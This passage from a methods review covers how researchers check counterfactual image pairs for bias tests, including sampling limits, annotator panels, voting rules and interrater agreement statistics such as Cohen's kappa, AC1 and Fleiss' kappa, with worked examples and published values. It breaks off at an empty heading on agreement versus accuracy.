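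### How much a sample of 100 can show

Suppose that the researchers review 100 images and find nothing wrong. If a proportion *p* of all images in the dataset are faulty, and the reviewed images are independent, the probability of finding no faults in *n* images is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

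*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100, this gives an upper limit of 2.95%, which can be approximated as 3/*n*. If a check of 100 images from the religious part of Cultural Counterfactuals found no faults, up to about 900 of the 30,978 images could still be faulty. Two faults in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 6%.

A bias test compares images within a set, so the share of faulty sets matters more than the share of faulty images. If 2.95% of images are faulty and the faults occur independently, about 16% of sets of six will contain at least one. The problem is larger in SocialCounterfactuals, where sets that vary race and gender have 12 images. Even if only 2.5% of images are faulty, 26% of these sets could contain at least one.

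In reality, images in the same set are not independent. They share a prompt, an occupation and much of their layout, so if one person faces away from the viewer, the others probably do too. When errors cluster in this way, fewer sets are affected, but the sample also contains less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent items as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

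Here *m* is the number of images per set and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same set. Howard and colleagues labeled 1,200 images, with *m* = 12. These would be equivalent to about 570 independent images if *ρ* were 0.1, about 185 if it were 0.5, and 100 if all images in a set always failed together.

The 12% figure for Middle Eastern women is less affected, because those 100 images come from 100 different sets. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 20%, but the figure is too far above those for the other groups for sampling error to be a plausible explanation.

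Random samples also often miss problems confined to a small part of a dataset. If the 158 occupations in SocialCounterfactuals were equally common, a random sample of 100 sets would have a 53% chance of containing no football players. Checking each occupation in turn, as Howard and colleagues did in their separate review, is a better way to find such problems. Problems confined to one demographic group are easy to miss too. A sample of 100 images spread evenly over six races includes about 17 of each, and finding no faults in 17 images is compatible with a failure rate of 16% for that race.

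Howard, Su and Fraser found that, for Middle Eastern people, four of six models matched survey data on income and values worse than chance. The images could have caused this result if the editor had inserted Middle Eastern people less accurately than others. A review of 100 images would have been too small to settle this, so in the 2026 study Howard and colleagues compared automated similarity scores for all 59,827 images. The inserted Middle Eastern people resembled their source pictures slightly more than people of any other race did, with an average score of 0.910 compared with 0.890 to 0.909. Inaccurate insertion is therefore an unlikely explanation, although similarity scores could miss smaller changes, such as a different expression.

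## Panels of independent annotators with written criteria

Some researchers leave the checking to recruited annotators who did not make the images. Each annotator judges alone, using written criteria that the researchers provide. The researchers still choose the questions and decide how to combine the answers, and these choices can affect the result as much as the annotators do.

### Five votes on each pair

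Jung and colleagues made two datasets this way, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, from the face photograph collections CelebA and LFW. They presented the results in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They used the 2022 editor InstructPix2Pix, so their failure rates may not apply to newer editors.

The researchers selected 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, with equal numbers of men and women, and instructed the editor to "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. To write the criteria for judging the results, they asked GPT-4o for masculine and feminine features, compiled a list of 20, and cut it to nine with advice from fairness experts, with makeup as the tenth feature.

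Five students compared each original with its edited version. Following the guidelines, they checked whether some of these ten features had changed accurately and whether other facial characteristics had stayed the same, then voted "correct" or "incorrect". Requiring only some of the features to change is sensible, because a photograph cropped at the chin can't show an Adam's apple. Jung and colleagues kept the pairs with at least three "correct" votes, which left 230 of the 720 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 of the 632 LFW pairs (23%).

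Annotators cast a single vote on both conditions for a valid pair, so the votes don't show why a pair failed. Jung and colleagues mention that some rejected images had hardly changed and others had changed in the wrong ways, but they don't report how many there were of each. The breakdown would help anyone improving the editor, because a stronger edit might fix the first problem and worsen the second. In CelebA, the annotators rejected more of the pairs that started with a man.

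Jung and colleagues paid annotators $18 per hour and $360 in total, which comes to 20 hours of work. The annotators cast five votes on each of 1,352 pairs, or 6,760 votes in all. Even if all 20 hours went into this task, they spent an average of about 11 seconds on each vote. That is enough time to notice a failed edit, but probably not to check ten features and then look for other changes.

A three-vote threshold can also accept many invalid pairs when most of the candidate pairs are invalid. Suppose a quarter of the candidate pairs are valid, and each annotator independently accepts 90% of the valid pairs and 20% of the invalid ones. The table gives the results for three thresholds.

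| "Correct" votes required | Share of all pairs kept | Share of valid pairs kept | Invalid pairs among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 29.1% | 99.1% | 14.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 23.5% | 91.9% | 2.1% |
| All 5 | 14.8% | 59.0% | 0.2% |

In this example, requiring four of the five votes would remove most of the remaining errors and lose few valid pairs. The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If a difference is hard to see, all five may miss it, and no voting rule would catch the error.

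### A second panel for the pairs that passed

Jung and colleagues had five other people check the pairs that had passed. These annotators answered separate questions about sex, blond hair, gray hair and smiling, and the majority answer counted.

| Result of the second check | CelebA-CF (230 pairs) | LFW-CF (144 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex changed correctly | 96.52% | 98.61% |
| Hair color and smiling preserved, average of three attributes | 95.98% | 93.75% |

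The percentages for sex correspond to 222 of the 230 CelebA pairs and 142 of the 144 LFW pairs. The released datasets still contain 230 and 144 pairs, so Jung and colleagues apparently did not remove the ten that failed.

The second row is harder to interpret because it averages over attributes, while a bias test needs pairs that are valid on every attribute. The average of 93.75% in LFW-CF means that annotators found a change in 27 of 432 judgments. If each change was in a different pair, 18.75% of the pairs had at least one of the three faults. If the faults overlapped as much as possible, 6.25% did. By the same reasoning, the share of faulty pairs in CelebA-CF is between 4% and 12%.

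The effect of these faults also depends on which attribute changed. Jung and colleagues used LFW-CF to test classifiers that recognize smiling, and an ordinarily trained classifier changed its answer for 18.06% of the pairs. If all 27 faults were changed smiles, nearly all of the changed answers could be correct responses to a different expression. This is the worst case, and the true effect is probably smaller. Reporting the three attributes separately would have narrowed the range of possible effects.

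The second panel checked only three non-target attributes, although CelebA has labels for 40 attributes. Jung and colleagues left out some attributes, such as having a big nose, because they are subjective, and others, such as wearing a hat, because they considered them already filtered. The panel was also not asked about pose, skin tone, background or hair length, even though the last is the main example in their theorem about latent attributes. The two percentages near 96% for CelebA-CF are therefore good evidence about sex, hair color and smiling, but little evidence about other attributes.

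Two other features of the design could have made the results look better. The annotators could see the original dataset's labels as a guide. A label such as "smiling" helps people apply a term consistently, but it may also encourage them to see a smile in the edited image. The second panel also saw only pairs that the first panel had passed, so its results don't measure how many valid pairs the first panel rejected. Including some rejected pairs would have measured that and tested whether the second panel could recognize a bad pair.

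### Graded ratings from nine people

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), by Hao Liang, Pietro Perona and Guha Balakrishnan, used a much larger panel. The researchers tested face recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Synthetic faces have no true identity, so they asked people whether the faces in a pair looked like the same person.

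One study started with 100 synthetic faces and made six versions of each, one for each combination of three races and two genders. It then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, producing 10,200 images. More than 2,000 annotators provided about 123,000 ratings of single images, using five-point scales for skin type, perceived gender, expression, age and how fake the face looked. Another 432,000 ratings covered 48,000 pairs of faces. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different".

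To combine the nine answers, Liang and colleagues removed the two highest and the two lowest and averaged the other five, which prevents one or two careless annotators from deciding the outcome. They treated a pair as the same person if the result was at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"). Suppose the nine ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The ordinary average is 0.31, so the pair would count as two different people, but the average of the middle five is 0.2, so it counts as one person.

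The standard deviation of the nine ratings was typically about 0.3, which Liang and colleagues call good consistency. This seems generous, because neighboring options on the scale are 0.25 apart and annotators who chose among the five options at random would produce a standard deviation of about 0.35. The average of the nine ratings is more reliable than a single rating, with a standard error of about 0.1, but a pair with a score of 0.3 could easily have received 0.2 or 0.4 from another nine people. Liang and colleagues repeated their analysis with those two values as the threshold, and the overall pattern of bias remained, so their conclusions about groups are more secure than their label for any one pair.

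The spread of ratings does not show why annotators disagreed. The faces may have been ambiguous, or some annotators may have used the ends of the scale more readily than others. A small spread also does not prove that the ratings are accurate.

Liang and colleagues removed faces that annotators considered clearly fake. Some had visual flaws, but others were men with hairstyles more typical of women. Under a narrow definition of gender, a valid pair can include a man with long hair, so a realism filter could remove valid pairs because they look unconventional.

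The 48,000 comparisons also paired only faces with the same intended race and gender, so nobody on the panel compared, for example, the Black and white versions of the same starting face. Those are the pairs that matter most for a bias probe. A researcher can still compare the ratings of the two single images, such as their scores for expression, but only for the attributes on the list.

Liang and colleagues did not ask about pose or lighting because they considered their control of these precise enough. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, later used faces from this project to test CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They found small differences in brightness between the race and gender groups. Deliberate changes in lighting affected CLIP's social judgments about as much as changes in age did. This shows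 that lighting was worth checking, but not that brightness distorted the results, because the deliberate changes were probably larger than the accidental differences.

### Choosing a caption

In another design, annotators match images with text. In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), Le, Lal and Howard generated 17,410 pairs of images from captions that differed in one noun, such as "a man" and "a woman". Most of the nouns were not demographic. Professional annotators saw one image at a time with both captions and chose the caption that fit better, "both" or "neither".

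| Annotator's choice | Images made from original captions | Images made from changed captions | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct caption | 79.1% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Wrong caption | 8.2% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 10.2% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Both | 2.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

The changed captions did worse, possibly because the generator had to keep the second image similar to the first. Like the caption check for SocialCounterfactuals, this design tests whether the target attribute is visible and checks little else in the picture. Showing both captions makes the test harder, because the annotator has to tell the intended image from its counterpart.

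The results depend heavily on the captions. When the changed noun referred to people, the error rate was about 45% (1,864 of 4,117), compared with 27% overall. Le and colleagues conclude that images of people are harder to generate, but some of these errors come from the captions rather than the images. The most common changes among the errors included "woman" to "girl" and "people" to "men", and a picture of several men fits both "people" and "men". The researchers examined 100 errors by hand and attributed 15 to captions of this kind and another 15 to annotators' mistakes on images without significant flaws.

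### Checklists and missed attributes

In *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) added a single feature, such as glasses, a beard or blue hair, to synthetic faces. Participants used a checklist to mark whether each of 17 features was present in the original face and in the edited one. They then said which face looked younger and by roughly how much, and whether the two images showed the same person.

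The researchers called the faces left and right, and did not tell participants that one was an edited version of the other. This makes it harder to guess the desired answer. The instructions also asked participants to "ignore any breaches of social norms", such as women with facial hair. A similar instruction might have prevented annotators in the study by Liang and colleagues from objecting to men with long hair.

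Annotators make many errors when they use long checklists. In a study by Ramesh and colleagues, 11 of the 751 pairs that had passed automated filters had distorted faces. For 540 of the other 740, at least one annotator's answers met all the requirements. Because annotators sometimes overlooked features, the researchers ran a second round on the pairs that had failed, and 43 more passed. They then removed 19 pairs because more than one annotator thought the faces belonged to different people, which left 564 pairs, or 75% of the original 751.

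Accepting a pair after one person's approval reduces the chance that annotator error will exclude a good pair. Seventeen features on two faces require 34 answers. If an annotator gets each answer right 98% of the time, all 34 will be right only about half the time, so a perfect pair would often fail. With three such annotators, the chance that at least one gets everything right is about 88%. The drawback is that one inattentive person can approve a bad pair. Also, the second round could only add pairs, because Ramesh and colleagues did not recheck those that had already passed.

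A better approach might be to take the majority answer for each feature and then apply the requirements. If three independent annotators are each right 98% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, and all 34 majority answers are right about 96% of the time. One annotator's occasional mistake would then rarely cause a good pair to be rejected, and no annotator could approve a bad pair alone.

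In *ContextBias* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, three annotators answered a checklist of 23 questions about each set of ten images, estimating how often each feature appeared. Their raw agreement was 91.4%, so annotators can evidently answer a long checklist consistently. However, they were describing sets of images, not looking for differences within counterfactual pairs.

### What different questions can catch

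In these designs, annotators judge the images by giving an overall verdict, completing a checklist or using a graded scale. A fourth option is free listing, in which annotators write down every difference they notice. The table compares all four as ways to check a counterfactual pair.

| Question format | Most useful for catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, as in the first panel of Jung and colleagues | Failed edits and obvious damage | Small changes, and the reason for a rejection |
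| Checklist, as in Ramesh and colleagues | Features that appear or disappear | Anything not on the list, and changes of degree |
| Graded scale, as in Liang and colleagues | Small changes that recur across many pairs | Anything without a scale |
| Free listing | Changes the researcher did not expect | Differences that annotators don't notice or think worth mentioning |

Suppose an editor turns a woman in scrubs into a man and slightly narrows her broad smile. An annotator giving an overall verdict may accept the pair because the smile is still there. With a checklist item for whether each person is smiling, the annotator will record "yes" twice. On a graded scale, the annotator might rate the woman's smile 0.8 and the man's 0.7.

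A difference of 0.1 between the average ratings of two images would be too small to detect in a single pair. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and nine people rate each image, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.14. Over 200 pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.01, ignoring real variation between pairs, so a consistent difference of 0.1 would be easy to detect. Graded scales are therefore especially useful for finding confounds.

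Scales and checklists require the researcher to know what to ask. A researcher would probably not have put "type of football" on a checklist before seeing that the sport in SocialCounterfactuals changed with race. An annotator asked to list the differences between two players could have reported the change. But an annotator who does not mention the background may have seen that it stayed the same or may never have looked at it. Annotators also describe the same difference in different words, so researchers have to group the answers before calculating agreement.

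The formats work best together. A researcher could ask a few people to list the differences they see within a small sample of pairs, use their answers to write a checklist, and add graded scales for attributes that vary by degree, such as smiling or apparent age. Annotators could give their overall verdict last. If many pairs pass the checklist but fail the overall verdict, the checklist probably omits a relevant difference.

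### Who should be on the panel

People are generally better at recognizing faces from their own racial group than faces from other groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. One explanation, the contact hypothesis, is that people learn to tell faces apart through experience and usually have more experience with their own group. Liang and colleagues call the effect well known and acknowledge that they could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. Hausladen and colleagues describe the same annotators as diverse because they were recruited worldwide. Liang and colleagues' more cautious account deserves more weight because they ran the study.

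The effect concerns recognizing people, which is a somewhat different task from checking an edited pair. But someone who finds it harder to tell faces in a group apart will probably also miss more small changes to those faces, so the check itself could create a confound. Suppose that 20% of the pairs are faulty for each of two groups, and the panel catches 90% of the faults in one group and 70% in the other. Although the pair generator was equally accurate for both groups, 2.4% of the pairs that pass will be faulty in the first group and 7.0% in the second.

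Liang and colleagues found no clear differences in how annotators rated the identity of faces from different demographic groups. If most of their annotators had come from one group and had a strong other-race effect, some difference should have appeared. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't test for the effect directly, because they did not compare annotators of different races. Jung and colleagues describe their first panel as students and don't report the race or gender of either panel.

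Judging race is harder than judging gender. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators from the researchers' own lab labeled 600 generated portraits without knowing which method had produced them. Their Cohen's kappa was at least 0.98 for gender, but only 0.71 to 0.73 for race, which had five categories. If three annotators are enough to confirm a change of gender, a change of race may therefore need more. The annotators' backgrounds may also matter more for race, because disagreement is more likely.

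Questions about specific features, such as expression or apparent age, are clearer than asking whether two images show the same person. The same-person question makes sense if the edit added glasses. If the edit changed the person's race, some annotators will say no because the race is different, and others will say yes because everything else matches.

Annotators can gain relevant experience from training as well as from their background. In a separate survey about distorted faces, Ramesh and colleagues showed participants five examples with explanations, then gave them three practice faces and pointed out wrong answers. This teaches participants what the researchers mean by "distorted", but it also makes them more likely to share the researchers' blind spots.

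A sensible panel would include people from each racial group shown in the images, and the researcher would record each annotator's self-reported race and gender. The researcher could assign annotators from several groups to every pair and compare how often each group rejects them. If Black annotators reject twice as many edited Black faces as white annotators do, a simple majority vote could hide that difference, especially if most of the panel is white. Someone should review the disputed pairs before using them in a bias probe.

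## Cohen's kappa for pair judgements: calculation, pitfalls and published values

Researchers usually summarize disagreement between two annotators in a single number, most often Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Kappa is easy to misread for counterfactual pairs. Most pairs in a usable dataset are valid, so annotators label nearly all of them valid, and kappa can then be low even if the annotators rarely disagree.

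### Calculating kappa

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, independently check 200 pairs that have already passed an automated filter. They mark each pair "pass" or "fail".

| | Ben passes | Ben fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana passes** | 184 | 6 | 190 |
| **Ana fails** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 190 | 10 | 200 |

They agree on 184 passes and 4 failures, so their raw agreement, *p*ₒ, is 188/200 = 0.94.

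Two people who pass almost everything will often agree without looking at the images. Ana and Ben each pass 95% of the pairs. If they assigned their labels at random, both would pass a given pair with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and both would fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the sum of the two:

*p*ₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

This leaves room for 0.095 more agreement, and Ana and Ben achieved 0.035 of it. Kappa is the ratio of these two numbers:

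κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Now suppose Ana and Ben check 200 unfiltered pairs from the pair generator, many more of which are bad. They agree on 94 passes and 94 failures and again disagree about 12 pairs, six in each direction. Their raw agreement is still 0.94, but each now passes only half of the pairs, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.44/0.5 = 0.88.

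Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance. Chance would produce 19 disagreements in the filtered sample and 100 in the unfiltered one, so the same 12 disagreements give a kappa of about 0.37 in the filtered sample and 0.88 in the unfiltered one.

This is the prevalence effect, but the kappa of 0.37 is still informative. Of the ten pairs Ana failed in the filtered sample, Ben also failed only four. That is poor agreement for a check meant to find bad pairs, and the raw agreement of 94% does not show it. Still, Ana and Ben are clearly not guessing. If each had failed ten pairs at random, they would have agreed on an average of 0.5 failures instead of four.

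The 0.37 is also very imprecise. For *n* pairs, an approximate standard error of kappa is

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The standard error of kappa is about 0.18 for the filtered sample, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.71. The interval for the unfiltered sample is 0.81 to 0.95. Estimating kappa to within 0.1 would take about 2,400 filtered pairs but only about 90 unfiltered ones.

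### AC1 and agreement on failures

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1 in 2008. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is

*p*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the average share of pairs that the annotators pass. For the filtered sample, *q* is 0.95 and *p*ₑ is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93. As one label becomes more common, Cohen's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and Gwet's approaches 0. The idea behind AC1 is that annotators guess only on difficult items, so passing nearly everything is not in itself a sign of guessing.

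That is reasonable, but AC1 can be high even when raters completely fail to agree on what a bad pair looks like. Suppose that Ana and Ben both pass 188 pairs and disagree about the other 12, each failing six that the other passes. Kappa falls to −0.03, while AC1 rises slightly to 0.94.

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AC1 of 0.741 and average raw agreement of 0.775 for a dataset of photographs from the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two false ones. Two annotators judged whether the image supported each statement, using the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure". If AC1 covers all three labels and the two annotators had similar label frequencies, these figures imply a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.14. The annotators disagreed about 22.5% of the time, only slightly less than the 26% or so expected by chance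 from their label frequencies. Both coefficients can be correct, but they give very different impressions of how well the annotators agreed.

A simpler addition is to report agreement on failures alone. This is twice the number of agreed failures, divided by the total number of failures the two annotators recorded:

2 × 4 / (10 + 10) = 0.40

The same calculation for passes gives 0.97. The 0.40 directly measures how well Ana and Ben agree on the pairs a researcher would want to remove. It ignores the 184 pairs they both passed and depends on very few cases. A share of 4 in 10 has a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.74.

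*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), a study of the geography of image datasets, reports agreement on positive and negative labels separately, the average of the two, and a version of kappa. For Ana and Ben's filtered sample, that average would be 0.68, well below the raw agreement of 0.94, because it gives the rare failures as much weight as the passes.

### When one annotator is stricter

In the examples so far, Ana and Ben fail the same number of pairs. Suppose instead that Ana fails 16 of the 200 and Ben fails four, all of which Ana also fails. They still disagree about 12 pairs, and kappa barely changes, from 0.37 to 0.38.

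In the original sample, though, each annotator failed pairs that the other considered valid. Here, Ana and Ben may agree on which pairs are worst but draw the line in different places. Clearer instructions, such as how much a smile may change before the pair fails, would probably remove most of the disagreement. The four counts in the table distinguish these situations, but kappa alone doesn't.

Something similar may have happened in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of texts about social groups. Two trained annotators labeled texts for relevance to six topics, including race and body weight. Kappa was lowest for body weight, at 0.690, even though raw agreement was 89.6%. The researchers attribute this to one annotator using the label more often than the other, not to disagreement about clear cases. That is plausible, but a reader would need the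 full table of counts to confirm it.

### Kappa before and after filtering

Researchers can measure kappa on all generated pairs or only on those that passed an earlier check. This choice can affect kappa more than the annotators' skill does. If two annotators each judge 90% of good pairs and 90% of bad pairs correctly, and their errors are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. Their raw agreement is therefore 82% whatever the share of bad pairs, but kappa changes with that share.

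| Share of bad pairs | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Each annotator correctly fails 90% of the bad pairs and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. If 5% of pairs are bad, each annotator therefore fails 14% of all pairs (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Most of these failures are false alarms, and the two annotators rarely raise the same one because their errors are independent.

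Jung and colleagues had one panel filter their pairs and a second panel check those that passed. If the first panel in such a design reduced the share of bad pairs from 50% to 5%, the hypothetical annotators above would have a kappa of 0.64 before filtering and 0.25 afterwards. A better filter therefore lowers kappa, which gives researchers who want a high value a reason to measure it before filtering.

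Kappa measured before filtering is a better test of whether annotators can tell good pairs from bad ones, because the sample includes enough bad pairs to judge. But the result describes the annotators, not the quality of the finished dataset. The same applies to a sample that deliberately includes extra rejected pairs.

### Degrees of change and more than two annotators

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. This makes little sense if annotators choose between "unchanged", "slightly changed" and "clearly changed", because the first and last labels are further apart than either is from the middle one. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. The most common version uses quadratic weights, where a disagreement is weighted by the square of the number of steps between the labels, so two steps count four times as much as one.

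Suppose that two annotators judge the expression in 100 pairs. Both choose "unchanged" for 60 pairs, "slightly changed" for 10 and "clearly changed" for 10. For the other 20, one chooses "unchanged" and the other "slightly changed", ten times each way. They would be expected to disagree on 46 pairs by chance, so ordinary kappa is 1 − 20/46 ≈ 0.57. Of those 46 disagreements, 32 would be one step apart and 14 would be two steps apart. Quadratic weighting counts a two-step disagreement four times, which gives a weighted total of 32 + 14 × 4 = 88. The 20 actual disagreements are all one step apart, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 20/88 ≈ 0.77. Both values come from the same labels, so a researcher who reports 0.77 has to say that it is weighted.

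Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With more annotators, researchers can average kappa over every pairing of annotators or use Fleiss' kappa, which needs the same number of labels for each item. For each counterfactual image pair, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of annotator pairings that agree. Five annotators form ten pairings. All ten agree after a 5 to 0 vote, six after a 4 to 1 vote, and four after a 3 to 2 vote, so a majority vote can accept an image pair on which most pairings disagree. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares across image pairs and corrects for chance using the label frequencies of all annotators together.

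Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it can handle ordered scales and missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with a small correction for sample size. For Ana and Ben's filtered sample, it is 0.37, the same as kappa after rounding. Alpha is most useful when different people label different parts of a dataset. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), for example, researchers erased objects from scenes and had 14 people check whether the objects were gone, with two people assigned to each of seven batches of images. Nobody saw all of the images, so a researcher would need either a separate Cohen's kappa for each batch or a single alpha.

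Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also estimate chance agreement from the label frequencies, so the prevalence effect lowers them too when nearly every pair passes.

### The Landis and Koch labels

Researchers often describe kappa in words taken from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch.

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
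| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions arbitrary. A more serious problem is that the same word can describe very different situations. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, raw agreement was 93.6% for sexuality and 93.4% for skin tone. Kappa was 0.871 for sexuality, which is "almost perfect", and 0.725 for skin tone, which is only "substantial". Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each value:

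*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement is about 0.50 for sexuality and 0.76 for skin tone. If there were two labels and the annotators used each at similar rates, they gave the rarer label to nearly half of the texts about sexuality but only about 14% of those about skin tone. The difference in wording reflects the mix of texts, not how often the annotators disagreed.

Kappa values in the same descriptive category can also reflect different rates of disagreement. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of risks from image generators, two annotators had a kappa of 0.776 when labeling gender bias and 0.719 when labeling damaged images. Both values count as "substantial", but the annotators disagreed on 10.4% of the damage labels, more than twice the 4.4% for gender bias.

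The descriptions also don't reflect uncertainty or purpose. The interval for Ana and Ben's filtered sample runs from "slight" to "substantial", so calling the result "fair" suggests more precision than the data allow. No fixed cutoff suits every use. Annotators who often disagree about single pairs can still give a good estimate of the average change in expression over a whole dataset, but they would be a poor choice for deciding which pairs to delete.

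### Published values for pair validity

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent gender of people in generated pictures of workers, and selected 5,924 pairs for testing vision-language models. One program checked that each image showed exactly one person, and another checked the person's apparent gender. The main text describes no human check and gives no human agreement figure. The programs tested whether apparent gender changed, but not whether the clothing, expression or background stayed the same. Calculating kappa for whether those details stayed the same would require people to compare the two images in each pair.

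*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports a figure for a closely related question, although its images are unrelated to demographics. The study tests whether AI models that grade image edits respond to irrelevant visual cues, such as a small inset picture. The test works only if adding the cue leaves the edit unchanged, just as a bias probe works only if the non-target attributes stay the same. Annotators therefore judged whether each cue had changed the edit, choosing "no", "slightly" or "yes".

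Two annotators labeled 60 items and disagreed on one, giving a raw agreement of 98.3% and a kappa of 0.893. This kappa is consistent with both annotators answering "no" for 55 items, so it depends on about five items where at least one of them reported a change. One more disagreement would have reduced it to about 0.79.

The choice of threshold mattered much more than this disagreement. The researchers had decided in advance to count only "yes" as a failure, and the inset then failed in 2 of 30 images, compared with none of the 30 control images. When they also counted "slightly", the inset failed in 11 of 30, and the controls still had no failures. A researcher checking counterfactual pairs also has to decide whether a slightly changed smile counts as a failure, and a high kappa does not show where to set that threshold.

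### Published values for related judgments

Other studies report kappas for tasks that resemble a pair check but have annotators judge something else. For its checklist, *ContextBias* reports an average kappa of 0.912 between two annotators and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.91).

A kappa of 0.912 with raw agreement of 0.914 implies that chance agreement was only about 2%. That is surprisingly low for a checklist in which many questions have only a few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two annotators who answer "yes" equally often will agree by chance at least half the time.

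One possible explanation is that the calculation pooled the answers to all 23 questions into one list of labels. An answer about lighting then counts as a possible match for an answer about hair color, which makes chance agreement look very small. If chance agreement within each question were 50%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.83. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 implies a chance agreement of about 22%, which suggests that the researchers calculated the two statistics differently. Calculating a separate kappa for each question would avoid the problem.

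Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, present ProtoBias, a dataset for testing whether automatic scoring methods score a familiar-looking image above one that matches the prompt. Six annotators saw 900 prompts, each with two images, and chose the image that matched better or declared a tie. One image fit the prompt but showed a less typical subject, while the other showed a more typical subject but got a detail wrong, such as the number of books on a desk. In a third of the examples, the contrast involved a social stereotype about religion, nationality or sexual orientation.

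Roy and colleagues report quadratic weighted kappa for every pair of annotators. The values range from 0.405 to 0.874 and average 0.681. Much of the spread comes from the fourth annotator, whose kappas with the other five average 0.56, while those five average 0.76 among themselves. The fourth annotator may have been careless or may have noticed something the others missed. Researchers can't tell which from the kappas, but they can see whose answers to review.

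Examples involving social groups had the lowest agreement, at 0.648, compared with 0.705 for animals and 0.691 for objects. These values are not comparable with an ordinary kappa for pair validity because the annotators chose the better of two images. Also, if the calculation placed ties between the two preferences, a disagreement between a tie and a preference counted only a quarter as much as one between opposite preferences.

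*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) used the images from PAIRS, but its annotators judged text. Models described each image twice, once normally and once after being told that the person might have a disability. Two annotators read 120 responses and marked whether mentioning the disability had introduced unsupported claims, stereotypes or pitying language, or had led the model to refuse. Kappa was 0.81 for unsupported claims and 0.85 to 0.88 for the other three questions.

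The highest value, 0.88 for stereotypes, may depend on very few responses. In the main experiment, an automated judge found stereotypes in an average of about 4% of the responses from the five models in the annotators' sample. At that rate, about five of the 120 sampled responses would contain stereotypes. If both annotators marked the same four responses as stereotyped and only one of them marked a fifth, kappa would be 0.88.

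| Study | What annotators judged | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* | Whether an added cue changed the underlying image edit | Kappa 0.893 |
| *ContextBias* | Visible attributes in sets of ten generated images | Average kappa 0.912 |
| *EquiSteer* | Gender and eyeglasses in single generated portraits | Kappa at least 0.98 |
| *EquiSteer* | Race in the same kind of portrait, with five options | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 |
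| Roy and colleagues | Which of two images fits a prompt better | Weighted kappa 0.405 to 0.874 |
| Panda and colleagues | Problems in written descriptions of images | Kappa 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Mousi and colleagues | Whether an image supports a statement | Average AC1 0.741 |

Only the first row concerns an unwanted change between two versions of an image. The other rows show that people can often label attributes consistently, which is useful for checking whether the target attribute is visible. They are weak evidence about whether annotators would agree that everything else stayed the same, because annotators would have to search two images for an unspecified difference.

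### Why agreement is not accuracy

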